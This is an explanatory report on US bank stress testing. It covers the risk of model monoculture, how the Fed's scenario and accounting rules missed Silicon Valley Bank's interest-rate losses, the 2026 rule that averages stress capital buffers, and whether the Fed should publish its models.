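It may be unwise to make every large bank depend on the same model if nobody can fully check it. In 2013 Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, warned of a "model monoculture" in which banks' models all resemble the Fed's and fail in the same way. That year Til Schuermann, a consultant and former New York Fed economist, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that the stress tests could add risk by pushing banks towards the Fed's models.

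Schuermann used it to criticize the tests, while the Fed has used it to justify secrecy. Fed staff told GAO that if the Fed disclosed more, banks would imitate the official models instead of building ones that suited their own risks. Some of the bank officials GAO interviewed said they understood this, but others complained that they couldn't work out why their banks had done badly.

The evidence for copying is weak, as the earlier comparison of the banks' projections with the Fed's showed. The banks' incentives have also changed. Until it introduced the stress capital buffer in 2020, the Fed used the banks' own results as well as its own to decide whether the banks had enough capital. GAO thought this discouraged banks from testing themselves rigorously.

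But banks can all miss the same risk without copying anything. Suppose the Fed's model projects losses of 8 percent on commercial property loans, and actual losses in the next recession are 12 percent. Every bank whose buffer depends on the model will hold too little capital against those loans, and they will all find out at once. Because the loans will require too little capital, banks also have a reason to make more of them.

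Letting each bank use its own model would be safer only if the banks' mistakes were independent. Before 2008, many models shared the assumption that house prices would not fall much nationwide, and some European banks appear to have changed their models in ways that lowered their projected losses. With a single official model, validators at least have only one model to check, and fixing an error in it corrects every bank's requirement.

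The fixed minimum capital requirement, the surcharge for the largest banks and the floor under the buffer don't depend on the Fed's model. These simpler requirements limit the damage when the model is too lenient, which is a good reason to keep them even if the model improves.

Banks' stress tests are more uniform in their scenario than in their models. Even banks that disagree with the Fed about nearly every loss rate project their losses in the Fed's recession. A validator checking whether a model responds properly to that recession may not notice a danger the scenario leaves out, such as the rising interest rates that hurt Silicon Valley Bank.

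## What did the stress tests miss before Silicon Valley Bank failed?

At the end of 2022, ten weeks before Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed, its parent company had a CET1 ratio of 12 percent, two percentage points above the average for comparable large US banks.

SVB's main customers were technology start-ups and the venture capital funds behind them. These customers raised huge sums in 2020 and 2021 and deposited much of the money at SVB, which tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. The bank put most of the new money into Treasury bonds and government-backed mortgage bonds. Such bonds almost never default, but they lose value when market interest rates rise, and long-dated bonds lose the most. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* compares the company with its peers at the end of 2022:

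| | SVB's parent | Comparable large banks |
|---|---|---|
| Securities, share of assets | 55% | 25% |
| Uninsured deposits, share of deposits | 94% | 41% |
| CET1 ratio | 12% | 10% |

Deposits are uninsured above $250,000, so a start-up with $10 million at SVB stood to lose money if the bank failed.

During 2022 the Fed raised interest rates from near zero to about 4.5 percent. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) puts the bank's unrealised losses, the losses it would have taken by selling its bonds, at $17.7 billion at the end of 2022, up from $1.6 billion a year earlier. The bank's equity was $15.5 billion.

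On 8 March 2023 SVB's parent announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise over $2 billion in new capital. Customers took this as a sign of distress, and on 9 March they withdrew $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits. The bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. For comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days before it failed in 2008. California's bank regulator closed SVB on the morning of 10 March.

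### The bank had never taken the Fed's test

Before 2018, the supervisory stress test covered banks with at least $50 billion in assets. A 2018 law raised the general threshold to $250 billion but let the Fed include banks above $100 billion. The Fed included them in its 2019 rule, with a test every other year and a long phase-in. SVB's parent crossed $100 billion in June 2021, and its first test was due in 2024.

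The Federal Reserve calculates that under the old rules, SVB would have taken its first supervisory test in 2020 and one every year after that. It would also have had to keep running its own stress tests, including scenarios built around its particular weaknesses. It had run its own tests yearly from 2014 until the 2018 law ended the requirement.

The design of the test probably mattered more than the delay. Three more rounds of the ordinary test would not have revealed the danger of a sharp rise in rates, because the scenario left it out. The bank's own scenarios might have been more useful, but only if its managers had thought to include such a rise.

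### The scenario pointed the other way

Central banks usually cut interest rates in a deep recession, so the Fed's severely adverse scenario has rates falling, or staying low if they are already low. Falling rates raise bond prices, so SVB's bonds would have gained value in such a scenario, although the bank would have earned less interest on its loans.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* describes how, in early 2022, SVB's managers became more concerned about falling interest rates than rising ones. In March they began removing the hedges that protected the bank's interest income against rising rates, and by July they had removed them all. A supervisory stress test that assumed falling rates could easily have encouraged this mistake.

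The stress test scenario did not include a rise in interest rates, so it mattered much less that Silicon Valley Bank had not been tested. But adding a rise in rates would not have been enough to reveal the bank's losses, because of how the bank accounted for its bonds.

### Most of the losses never reached the capital ratio

A bank that intends to keep a bond until it matures can classify it as "held to maturity" and record it at cost. This is sensible for a government bond, because the government will repay it in full, and a bank that never has to sell it never takes a loss from a fall in its market price. Banks record other bonds as "available for sale", at market value, but SVB's parent was allowed to leave the resulting gains and losses out of its regulatory capital.

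Suppose a bank has $50 billion of government bonds, $50 billion of business loans, $93 billion of deposits and $7 billion of equity. The bonds have a risk weight of zero, so the bank has $50 billion of risk-weighted assets and a CET1 ratio of 14 percent. Each $100 of bonds pays $2 a year for seven years and then returns the $100. If market rates rise from 2 to 5 percent, an investor will pay only:

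Value = 2/1.05 + 2/1.05² + … + 2/1.05⁷ + 100/1.05⁷ = $82.64

If the bank classifies all its bonds as held to maturity, and we ignore taxes and any change in the value of the loans, the result is:

| $ billion, except the ratio | Rates at 2% | Rates at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds at market value | 50.0 | 41.3 |
| Bonds in the accounts | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| CET1 capital | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| CET1 ratio | 14% | 14% |
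| Equity with bonds at market value | 7.0 | −1.7 |

The bonds have lost $8.7 billion, more than the bank's equity, and the regulatory ratio hasn't changed. If rates had instead fallen to 1 percent, the bonds would have gained about $3.4 billion.

The bank can survive this as long as its depositors stay. If they leave and it has to sell some of these bonds, it generally has to record the whole portfolio at market value. Its accounts would then show that it was insolvent.

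The Federal Reserve calculated that counting losses on available-for-sale bonds, as the rules before 2019 would have required, would have lowered the CET1 ratio of SVB's parent from 12.1 to 10.4 percent at the end of 2022. That is still a comfortable ratio, but it leaves out losses on held-to-maturity bonds, which made up 85 percent of the company's bond losses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Banks’ Unrealized Losses, Part 2*. Deducting those losses too, with the same tax adjustment, would have left a ratio of about 0.5 percent.

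So the old capital rules would have revealed only a small part of the problem. They might have revealed less than this calculation suggests, because SVB would have had a reason to classify even more of its bonds as held to maturity.

### A capital ratio doesn't measure the risk of a run

SVB's reliance on uninsured deposits, together with its large bond losses, helps explain why it failed when it did. *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023) found that about 500 US banks, or 10 percent, had larger unrecognised losses relative to their size than SVB. A similar share had less capital. But only 1 percent of banks relied more heavily on uninsured deposits, which funded 78 percent of SVB's assets.

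In older theories of bank runs, a bank fails because it can't sell its loans quickly. This doesn't fit SVB, since cash and securities that it could sell made up 62 percent of its assets. Jiang and colleagues therefore built a model of a run on a bank whose assets are easy to sell:

1. While rates are low, the bank's assets are worth enough to repay every uninsured depositor, so nobody has a reason to rush.
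2. When rates rise, the assets lose value. The bank can still be profitable, because it pays many depositors less than the market rate.
3. That profit disappears if the depositors leave. Beyond a certain loss in asset values, the bank survives if uninsured depositors stay and fails if enough of them go.
4. Each uninsured depositor who expects the others to go is then better off going first.

The stress test projects losses and revenue over nine quarters. It does not model a deposit run like the one at SVB, which lost a quarter of its deposits in a day.

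Bank regulators address this danger with separate rules, mainly the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals under stress. The 2019 changes exempted SVB from this rule. Had the full rule applied, the bank would have been about $14 billion short in February 2023, with a ratio of 83 percent. These figures imply a requirement of roughly $80 billion, while customers withdrew or tried to withdraw $142 billion in two days. Compliance would have made SVB safer and might have forced it to act sooner, but the required assets would not have covered the run.

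Of the four gaps, the exclusion of bond losses from capital and the failure to consider a run seem the most important, and each made the other worse. The accounting was based on the assumption that SVB could keep its bonds until they matured, but depositors could make that impossible in a day by withdrawing their money.

### What would a test with rising rates have shown?

Jiang and colleagues ran something close to such a test on the whole US banking system. They used market prices to estimate how much value banks' bonds and loans had lost from early 2022 to early 2023. The average bank's assets had lost 10 percent of their value, and those of the worst-hit 5 percent of banks had lost about 20 percent or more. In total, assets were worth $2.2 trillion less than banks' accounts showed, an amount similar to the system's total capital.

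The study then tested whether banks could still repay their remaining depositors if some or all of the uninsured ones withdrew their money, and many could not. First Republic and Signature Bank, which also failed in 2023, had both large losses and many uninsured deposits, a combination the study treats as dangerous.

But most of the banks the test identified as being at risk were still open in early 2024. By then, the government had guaranteed all deposits at SVB and Signature and offered banks emergency loans. The test also can't estimate how likely a run is at any particular bank, because that depends on what depositors expect one another to do. A supervisor who had run it in 2022 would have had a long list of vulnerable banks, with SVB high on it, but couldn't have known which would fail.

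The calculation for SVB itself is short. Seru, one of the paper's authors, starts with $200 billion of assets whose average duration is 3.8 years. Duration measures how sensitive a price is to interest rates: a bond with a duration of 3.8 years loses roughly 3.8 percent when rates rise by one point. A three-point rise therefore costs:

$200 billion × 3.8 × 3% = $22.8 billion

He offsets this with a gain of $1.8 billion on the deposits, leaving a loss of $21 billion against $15 billion of equity. The estimate is rough, but it needs none of the loan-level data the Fed collects for its own test.

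*Monetary Tightening, Commercial Real Estate Distress, and US Bank Fragility* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023) adds losses on commercial property loans to the same researchers' earlier analysis. It concludes that, given what US banks held in early 2022, higher interest rates threatened them more than borrowers' defaults, which are the main focus of the Fed's stress test.

### The examiners had already seen the weaknesses

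Perhaps supervisors didn't need a stress test to see that SVB was in trouble. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review blames SVB's managers first, but also finds that supervisors underestimated the bank's problems and were too slow to make it fix the ones they found. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers.

The warnings on interest rates were especially clear. SVB had a limit on how much a rise in rates could reduce the long-term value of its equity, and the yearly examinations in 2020, 2021 and 2022 all showed it was breaching that limit. Examiners mentioned some of the weaknesses informally but made no formal finding on interest rate risk until November 2022. They had considered a full examination of that risk for 2022 but put it off until the third quarter of 2023.

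SVB was also failing its own internal stress test, which from July 2022 required it to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of withdrawals. By the end of August it was about $18 billion short. In October it changed the test's assumptions, which reduced the amount it needed by about $13 billion without adding any cash. It had similarly responded in April to the breach of its interest rate limit by assuming that deposits would stay longer. The Fed's review criticises both changes, but examiners knew about the October change at the time and planned to look into it the following year.

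Supervisors downgraded their rating of SVB's management in August 2022. They then spent more than seven months drafting an agreement under which SVB would fix its problems, but the bank failed before they delivered it. In mid-February 2023, Fed staff had named SVB in a briefing to the Board as an example of a bank with serious risks from rising rates.

The Inspector General found that examiners should have looked much more closely at how rising rates affected SVB's bonds. GAO's *Preliminary Review of Agency Actions Related to March 2023 Bank Failures* (2023) concluded that regulators had not escalated their concerns in time at either SVB or Signature. GAO had suggested in 2011 that the rules forcing regulators to act on a weak bank should use warning signs other than low capital. Regulators considered the change but didn't make it, so the rules didn't apply to SVB, whose capital ratio was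 high.

According to Reg Report's *Delay in taking early action against failed banks in '23* (2024), GAO's later report points to the Fed's procedures for turning a minor concern into an enforcement action. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness called the Fed's account of its own conduct selective and incomplete.

This evidence weakens the case that a better model would have saved SVB, because examiners had most of the facts and waited for more. Still, a stress test can take effect faster than an examiner's letter. Since 2020, a bad result has raised a bank's capital requirement by formula, without months of discussion. The existing test would not have forced SVB to raise capital in 2022, when investors were calmer, but one that captured the bond losses might have.

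### What has changed since

The Fed has since used additional "exploratory" scenarios, which don't affect capital requirements. Barr, who was in charge of supervision at the time, mentions one with stagflation (high inflation in a weak economy) and others in which large nonbank trading partners fail.

The 2023 exercise applied an extra market shock, with higher inflation and rising rates, to the trading books of the largest banks. The Fed concluded that they could withstand it. But the shock covered only trading positions, which banks record at market value, so it didn't test the kind of bond that hurt SVB.

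The 2024 scenarios came closer to what happened at SVB. In two of them, banks suddenly had to pay much more to keep their deposits, and in two others, several large hedge funds failed. Large banks as a group stayed above their minimum capital requirements. But paying more for deposits is a milder problem than losing them, and a result for the whole group can hide a very weak bank like SVB, which was weak when the average large bank was not.

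The main test still assumes that interest rates fall. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026), a note by the economist Juan Matias De Lucchi, argues that the test counts the extra income banks earn when rates are high but misses most of the losses on their bonds and loans. The projected fall in banks' combined CET1 ratio shrank from 2.8 percentage points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026. De Lucchi attributes this to higher projected revenue, in which rising long-term rates played a key part.

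De Lucchi also objects to the assumption that the Fed will cut rates when unemployment rises. If, for example, an oil shock pushed up prices during a recession, the Fed might keep rates high. Banks would then face loan defaults, bond losses and deposit withdrawals at once.

He is right about the missing scenario. The 2026 results give his first argument some support because net interest income played a part in them, though some of that income came from increased lending. The test also projected gains on securities, because yields fell in the scenario. His criticism applies less to the largest banks, which have to deduct losses on available-for-sale bonds from their capital, though they can still exclude losses on held-to-maturity bonds.

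A second scenario with high rates would help only if the test also counted the losses on those bonds. In its 2023 review, the Federal Reserve suggested reconsidering how capital rules treat interest rate risk and using reverse stress tests, which start from a bank's failure and work back to what could cause it. The hypothetical bank above would fail if rates rose by about 2.4 percentage points, wiping out its equity at market value, and depositors then withdrew enough to make it sell its bonds. From March 2022 to March 2023, the Fed's main interest rate rose by about 4.5 percentage points.

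## Why do banks' capital requirements jump from year to year?

JPMorgan Chase's stress capital buffer rose from 3.2 to 4.0 percent in 2022 and fell to 2.9 percent a year later. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets would have needed $8 billion more equity for the first change, and $11 billion less after the second. The Fed's announcements since 2020 give these buffers for four of the largest banks, in percent of risk-weighted assets:

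| Bank | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 3.3 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Citigroup | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Goldman Sachs | 6.6 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 3.4 |
| Morgan Stanley | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 4.3 |

All four buffers fell in 2025, Goldman's by 2.7 percentage points. The projected fall in the banks' combined CET1 ratio had shrunk from 2.8 points in 2024 to 1.8 in 2025, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. It shrank again in 2026, to 1.6 points, the smallest since the 2020 reform, Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*.

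The Fed measured these swings in its April 2025 proposal, *Modifications to the Capital Plan Rule and Stress Capital Buffer Requirement*. From 2020 to 2024 the average bank's buffer moved up or down by 65 basis points (0.65 percentage points) a year. The average was 37 basis points for the GSIBs and 102 for banks in Categories II and III. The GSIB figure is low partly because two of the eight, Bank of New York Mellon and State Street, stayed at the 2.5 percent floor throughout.

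### Separating the causes

The Federal Reserve lists four reasons why a bank's result changes:

- The bank's balance sheet, income or expenses have changed.
- The economy starts from a different point.
- The Fed has written a different scenario.
- The Fed has changed its models.

The second and third overlap, because the Fed adjusts parts of the scenario, such as the rise in unemployment, to the state of the economy. Other differences between the 2025 and 2026 scenarios were the Fed's choice. The 2026 recession was somewhat milder in Japan and developing Asia but harsher in the euro area and Britain, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, and the Fed softened the final market shock for certain mortgage bonds and commodities. Such changes can help one bank and hurt another that has taken no more risk.

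The proposal doesn't estimate how much each cause contributes. Even with all the data, there is no single right answer, because the causes multiply each other. Suppose a bank's loans grow from $100 billion to $110 billion, a harsher scenario raises the projected loss rate from 5 to 7 percent, and a new model raises every projected loss by a fifth. Projected losses go from $5 billion to $9.24 billion. We can split the increase by making the changes one at a time, but the split depends on the order:

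| Cause ($ billion) | Scenario, then loans, then model | Model, then loans, then scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 2.00 | 2.64 |
| Loan growth | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Model | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| Total | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The model accounts for 36 percent of the increase in one column and 24 percent in the other. The Fed could publish a range by rerunning past tests.

The Federal Reserve has isolated only the effect of model changes. It reran the test with the models it proposed in October 2025, which lowered buffers by 0.13 percentage points on average. That average isn't comparable to the typical yearly swing of 0.65 points, because increases at some banks cancel decreases at others in the average, while the yearly figure ignores the direction of each change.

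Morgan Stanley's 2025 appeal shows the effect of modelling decisions more cleanly, though only for one bank, because the scenario and the bank's portfolio stayed the same. The Fed changed two modelling decisions, and the bank's buffer fell by 0.8 percentage points, about twice the average yearly change for a GSIB. The bank had challenged the assumptions that hurt it most, so 0.8 points is probably near the upper end of the effect such decisions have.

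### How the Fed limits model changes

Until now the Fed has phased in its largest model changes over two years. If a new model would increase the projected fall in a bank's CET1 ratio by 0.8 percentage points, the first year's result includes only 0.4 points of that increase. The phase-in doesn't smooth changes caused by a new scenario or a different balance sheet.

In October 2025 the Fed proposed a second control, which was to seek public comment before using any "material" model change. A change would count as material if it moved the projected CET1 ratio by at least 20 basis points at any one bank, or by 10 on average. The final rule of September 2026 requires yearly comment on the scenarios and on important model changes, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Fed, bankaların stres testine yönelik değişiklikleri tamamladı*. 鲍 reports that the final rules largely match the proposals, so the thresholds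 are probably unchanged.

These thresholds are fairly strict for a single change, but small changes can add up if the Fed judges each one separately. Five changes that each raise the same bank's requirement by 15 basis points would raise it by 0.75 percentage points in total, even though none of them reaches the limit for one bank.

### The averaging rule and the freeze

The other final rule of September 2026 deals with all four causes at once, by averaging a bank's two latest results. In the formula below, D(t) is the largest projected fall in the bank's CET1 ratio in year t:

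SCB(t) = max([D(t) + D(t−1)]/2 + planned dividends(t), 2.5%)

In the Federal Reserve's example, a bank's capital ratio falls by 3.5 percentage points in one test and 5.5 in the next. The average fall is 4.5 points, and adding 1.5 points for planned dividends gives a buffer of 6.0 percent. Under the old formula, the buffer would have been 7.0 percent. The proposal left dividends out of the average because the bank chooses them and can still cut them after seeing its result.

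The 2.5 percent floor applies after the averaging, which slightly lowers the requirement for banks near the floor. For example, if a bank pays no dividends and its projected fall alternates between 1.5 and 3.5 points, its buffer without averaging alternates between 2.5 and 3.5 percent, for an average of 3.0. With averaging, its buffer is 2.5 percent every year. Across all banks, the Fed estimated that the proposal would have lowered the average buffer from 3.88 to 3.82 percent.

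Averaging also achieves most of what the old phase-in did, because a new model affects only one of the two results in its first year. The Fed therefore proposed to drop the phase-in. But Category IV banks usually take the test every other year, and the average covers only consecutive years. Under the proposal, these banks would get the full effect of a new model at once unless they volunteered for an extra test. The same would happen to a bank whose buffer the Fed recalculates after a merger.

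Averaging starts in 2028. The Fed chose that date so that both results would come from models on which the public had commented, 鲍 reports. For the same reason, in February 2026 the Federal Reserve froze existing buffers until 2027. The transition looks like this for a bank tested every year:

| Test | Effect on the buffer |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Sets the buffer on its own, and the freeze then keeps it in place |
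| 2026 | None |
| 2027 | Sets a new buffer on its own |
| 2028 | Averaged with the 2027 result |

The delay helped banks that did well in 2025. In August of that year, the Federal Reserve (2025) still expected to average the 2025 results with those of 2024 if it adopted the rule as proposed. As a rough estimate, averaging Goldman's two buffers would have given the bank about 4.8 percent, instead of the 3.4 percent it received and has kept since.

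Because of the freeze, the new buffers in 2027 will also reflect two years of changes in banks' balance sheets and in the scenario, along with new models. Averaging will not start until the following year, so 2027 could well bring the largest jumps of the decade.

### Does averaging halve the volatility?

The Fed expects its changes to reduce the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about 50 percent, according to 鲍. A simple statistical calculation gives the same figure under one assumption.

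Suppose a bank's results in different years are independent, and each has a standard deviation of s. (The standard deviation measures how far results typically lie from their average.) Without averaging, the yearly change is D(t) − D(t−1). The variances of the two results add up, so the change has a standard deviation of √2 × s, or 1.41s. With averaging, the change is:

[D(t) + D(t−1)]/2 − [D(t−1) + D(t−2)]/2 = [D(t) − D(t−2)]/2

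The middle year's result cancels, leaving half the difference between two independent results. The standard deviation of that is 0.71s, half what it was before.

But a bank's results are unlikely to be independent, since a credit card lender this year will be a credit card lender next year. Suppose the correlation between consecutive results is ρ, and between results two years apart ρ². (This is called a first-order process.) Then:

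- Without averaging, the standard deviation of the yearly change is s × √(2(1 − ρ)).
- With averaging, it is s × √(2(1 − ρ²))/2.
- The second divided by the first is √(1 + ρ)/2.

With a correlation of 0.5 the ratio is 0.61, so averaging reduces volatility by only 39 percent. With a correlation of 0.9 the reduction is 31 percent. In this model, averaging can reduce volatility by more than 50 percent only if a bad result tends to follow a good one.

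The Fed's historical estimates are mostly lower still. For the April 2025 proposal it recalculated buffers for 2020 to 2024 as if averaging had applied, and compared the average yearly change, in basis points:

| Banks | One test | Two-year average | Reduction | Three-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category I (GSIBs) | 37 | 21 | 44% | 21 |
| Categories II and III | 102 | 89 | 13% | 53 |
| Category IV | 48 | 44 | 8% | 37 |
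| All | 65 | 54 | 17% | 39 |

Category IV banks gain little because most don't take the test in consecutive years. The small reduction for Categories II and III is more surprising, and may be partly due to how the Fed measures volatility. When a bank's projected fall jumped from 3 to 5 points and stayed there, its buffer used to rise by 2 points in the first year and not at all in the second. With averaging, it rises by 1 point each year. The average yearly change is 1 point either way, although a bank can manage two small increases more easily than one large one. Dividends, which the rule doesn't average, also add some volatility.

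The earlier table shows that the effect of averaging depends heavily on how a bank's buffer moves over time. Averaging each bank's consecutive buffers only roughly applies the rule, because the buffers include dividends and the floor. It cuts the average yearly change from 2021 to 2025 by two-thirds for JPMorgan, whose buffer went up and down, but by only a tenth for Citigroup, whose buffer climbed for three years before falling.

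The Fed's estimate rose from 17 percent in 2025 to about 50 percent in 2026, perhaps because the later figure covers the whole package, which also includes a new framework for designing scenarios and the second market shock. The Fed may also have used different years or another measure. On the 2025 figures, averaging alone nearly halves volatility only for the GSIBs.

### A slower response when risk rises

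Averaging smooths out real increases in risk as well as noise. Suppose a bank takes more risk each year, and the projected fall in its capital ratio goes from 3 points to 4, 5 and then 6. The two-year averages are 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5, each half a point below the latest projection. If the bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, its capital requirement would be $5 billion too low for as long as the rise continues.

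Even without averaging, a buffer that takes effect in October relies mostly on accounts from the previous December, nine months earlier. Averaging raises the mean age of the data to 15 months, and the April 2025 proposal would also move the buffer's starting date to January, which would raise the mean age to 18 months.

In his note for the Levy Economics Institute, De Lucchi objects to the rule mainly because of this delay. He argues that buffers should rise as the financial system becomes more fragile, so that banks can draw on them in a crisis, and that averaging will hold them down just when test results start to worsen. He concedes that averaging has the opposite effect for now, because projected falls in capital have been shrinking. *DFAST averaging reform would hit 75% of tested banks*, an analysis by Risk.net, confirms this by showing that averaging the 2025 and 2026 results would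 have given 16 of the 22 banks that took both tests a larger fall in CET1 than the 2026 result alone.

The Federal Reserve accepts that averaging slows the response, but argues that a sudden increase in capital requirements harms banks and their borrowers. A bank can meet the increase by keeping more of its profits, but that takes time. It can sell shares, but investors may pay less because they suspect that managers who need capital in a hurry know something bad about the bank. It can also lend less, but if the increase came from a scenario that the Fed will replace next year, borrowers lose credit for no lasting gain in safety.

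This is a good argument for a bank like JPMorgan, whose buffer rose by 0.8 points and then fell by 1.1, because its business can hardly have become that much riskier in one year and then safer again in the next. It is a weaker argument for Citigroup, where three increases in a row from 2020 to 2023 suggested something more lasting. But after the first increase, nobody can tell whether it will last. The Fed considered a three-year average and rejected it as too slow. It also asked whether the latest test should count for more. If the latest result had a weight of two-thirds, and results were independent, volatility would fall by 42 percent, instead of 50 percent with equal weights. For a bank with steadily rising risk, the requirement would lag by a third of a year's increase instead of half.

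Most banks hold more capital than required, partly because the next test might raise the requirement. The Fed expects that steadier requirements may lead banks to hold less of this extra capital, and counts that as a benefit because they could lend more. But a bank that used to keep 1.5 percentage points above its requirement and now keeps 1 has less capital to absorb losses, even if the requirement hasn't changed. Banks could therefore be less safe than before even if average requirements barely move, as the proposal claims.

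Barr cast the only vote against the final rules, warning that the reform as a whole would significantly weaken the stress test and the banks' resilience, 鲍 reports. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, replied that the changes preserve the test's resilience and its sensitivity to risk. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, would go further than Barr. He thinks the Fed should stop using the test to set capital and use it instead to find weaknesses and press banks to fix them. He is listed as one of the staff contacts on the April 2025 averaging proposal.

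The Fed could have answered much of the objection about delay by applying increases at once and averaging only decreases. This would have protected against rising risk but kept the sudden increases that banks complain about most. None of the five alternatives in the Fed's proposal took this approach. One did the reverse, averaging increases and applying decreases at once, which would have lowered the average buffer to 3.73 percent without reducing volatility any more than the ordinary average.

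## Should the regulator publish its models?

A regulator can publish four different things about a stress test, and people who argue about its "transparency" often mean different ones:

| What the regulator publishes | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| The results | See how much capital each bank would lose |
| The scenarios | Put the same recession through other models |
| A description of the models | See which features of a loan affect its projected loss |
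| The equations and coefficients | Calculate the projected loss on any loan |

Publishing results can do harm. Banks that don't know which of them is weakest can agree to share losses, but nobody wants to share losses with a bank that has just done badly in a test. Goldstein and Leitner (2018) show in *Stress tests and information disclosure* that this can make disclosure harmful, although in some cases banks won't share losses without some disclosure. Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* gives a precedent from 1932, when Congress released the names of banks borrowing from a government rescue agency. Banks became reluctant to borrow, and an even bigger wave of failures followed.

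The Dodd-Frank Act requires the Fed to publish a summary of its stress test results. The current dispute is about whether it should also publish its models' equations and drafts of the scenarios.

### What was public, and when

- **Before 2019:** The Fed gave banks the final scenarios by 15 February each year. In 2013 it also explained how it designs them. Its account of the models was an appendix to the yearly results.
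- **From 2019:** The Fed described the structure of each model and listed the variables that mattered most. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) notes that it also showed how the models work on hypothetical loan portfolios, but still did not fully reveal them.
- **From October 2025:** The Fed published the equations and coefficients, together with draft scenarios for 2026. In December it added the combined quarter-by-quarter results of the 2025 test under both the old and the proposed models, according to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability Proposals Q&As* (2025).
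- **Under the final rule of 30 September 2026:** The Fed must ask for public comment every year on the scenarios and on important model changes. The Board adopted the rule by 6 votes to 1, with Barr against.

The October 2025 proposal had also passed by 6 to 1, according to GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models*. It included a yearly calendar, with draft scenarios by 15 October, final scenarios by 15 February and full model documentation by 15 May. The Fed would also have to answer substantive comments on a material model change before using it. (The threshold for "material" is the one described in the previous section.)

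SIFMA and five other trade groups wanted firmer promises from the Fed. They pointed out that banks submit their capital plans by 5 April, so documentation published in May would come too late to help banks prepare them. They also disliked phrases such as "will endeavor to", which leave the Fed free to disclose less.

### The case for publication

The Federal Reserve expects academics, analysts and banks to find ways to improve the models. Bowman made the same argument in February 2026 for delaying new buffers, saying that waiting for comments would give the Fed an "opportunity to correct any deficiencies in our supervisory models" (quoted in Reg Report, *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests*, 2026). Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, complains that confidentiality kept outsiders from independently checking the models' accuracy.

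This argument is strong because auditors found that the Fed's own reviewers were short of time and expertise. However, outsiders still lack the banks' confidential data.

Publication also helps banks plan. Suppose a bank is considering $10 billion of new commercial property loans and doesn't know whether the Fed's model will project losses of 6 or 10 percent on them, a difference of $400 million. The bank might hold spare capital in case it is 10 percent, or it might not lend. If the model's equations are published, the bank can calculate the projected losses before it decides.

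The Fed also expects publication to make it more accountable. When it assumes, for example, that a bank recovers only 10 percent of what a failed trading partner owes, it now has to defend that choice to everyone, not just to a bank that appeals. The Fed also hopes publication will help investors judge a bank's risks. The banks' lawsuit is based on their claim that they are entitled to fair notice of anything that sets their capital requirement.

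### Would banks game a published model?

Barr compares full disclosure to handing out the questions before a test. He expects banks to move into assets whose risk the models underestimate, which would lower their capital requirements without making them safer. If many banks bought the same assets, they would also be exposed to the same losses. And a bank that can predict its result may spend less on its own risk management.

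The problem for the Fed is that a bank can use the same calculation to plan for the stress test and to game it. Suppose the Fed's model gives two private companies a default probability of 3 percent because they belong to the same industry, country and rating group. The bank knows that the true probabilities are 2 percent for one and 4 percent for the other. A loan to the riskier company will earn more interest but require no more capital.

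But a bank could already have worked this out from the Fed's earlier descriptions of the models. With the coefficients, it could also calculate how much the trick is worth.

Barr's main example of gaming, the recession hedges of the late 2010s, also dates from before the equations were public. These "macro hedges" were cheap because investors thought a deep recession very unlikely.

Suppose a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets pays $10 million for a three-month contract that pays $2 billion if share prices fall by half. If the Fed counts the gain, the projected fall in the bank's capital ratio is 0.4 percentage points smaller before tax. The contract does protect the bank if share prices crash within three months. But if a recession builds up slowly, the bank must keep renewing the contract to stay protected, and the next one might cost $500 million as the danger becomes obvious.

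A bank could buy such a hedge if it knew roughly what the scenario would look like and that the Fed would count the gain, so keeping the equations secret didn't prevent it. According to Barr, supervisors eventually dealt with these hedges. The episode is therefore better evidence for keeping good examiners than for keeping the models secret, though a bank that has the equations could probably find more trades of this kind.

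The Fed can also make the test harder to game by using balance sheets from before it publishes the scenario, so that banks can't rearrange their loans to suit it. The 2025 proposal would therefore move the balance sheet date from 31 December to 30 September, two weeks before the deadline for the draft scenarios. The draft for the 2026 test came out in October 2025, before the balance sheet date of 31 December, but the freeze on buffers meant that no bank could lower its requirement by rearranging its loans. Governor Lisa Cook called the freeze necessary to preserve the test's credibility, according to FindKnowDo.

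The Fed proposed to pick the date for trading positions from a window of a year instead of five months, so that banks can't adjust their positions to look safer on that date. The trade groups object because banks would have to keep daily records of their trading positions for a year. They also object to the earlier balance sheet date, because a buffer starting in January would be based on accounts that were already 15 months old. Both are drawbacks of publishing the scenarios in draft, which the banks had asked for.

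### How secrecy can make banks too cautious

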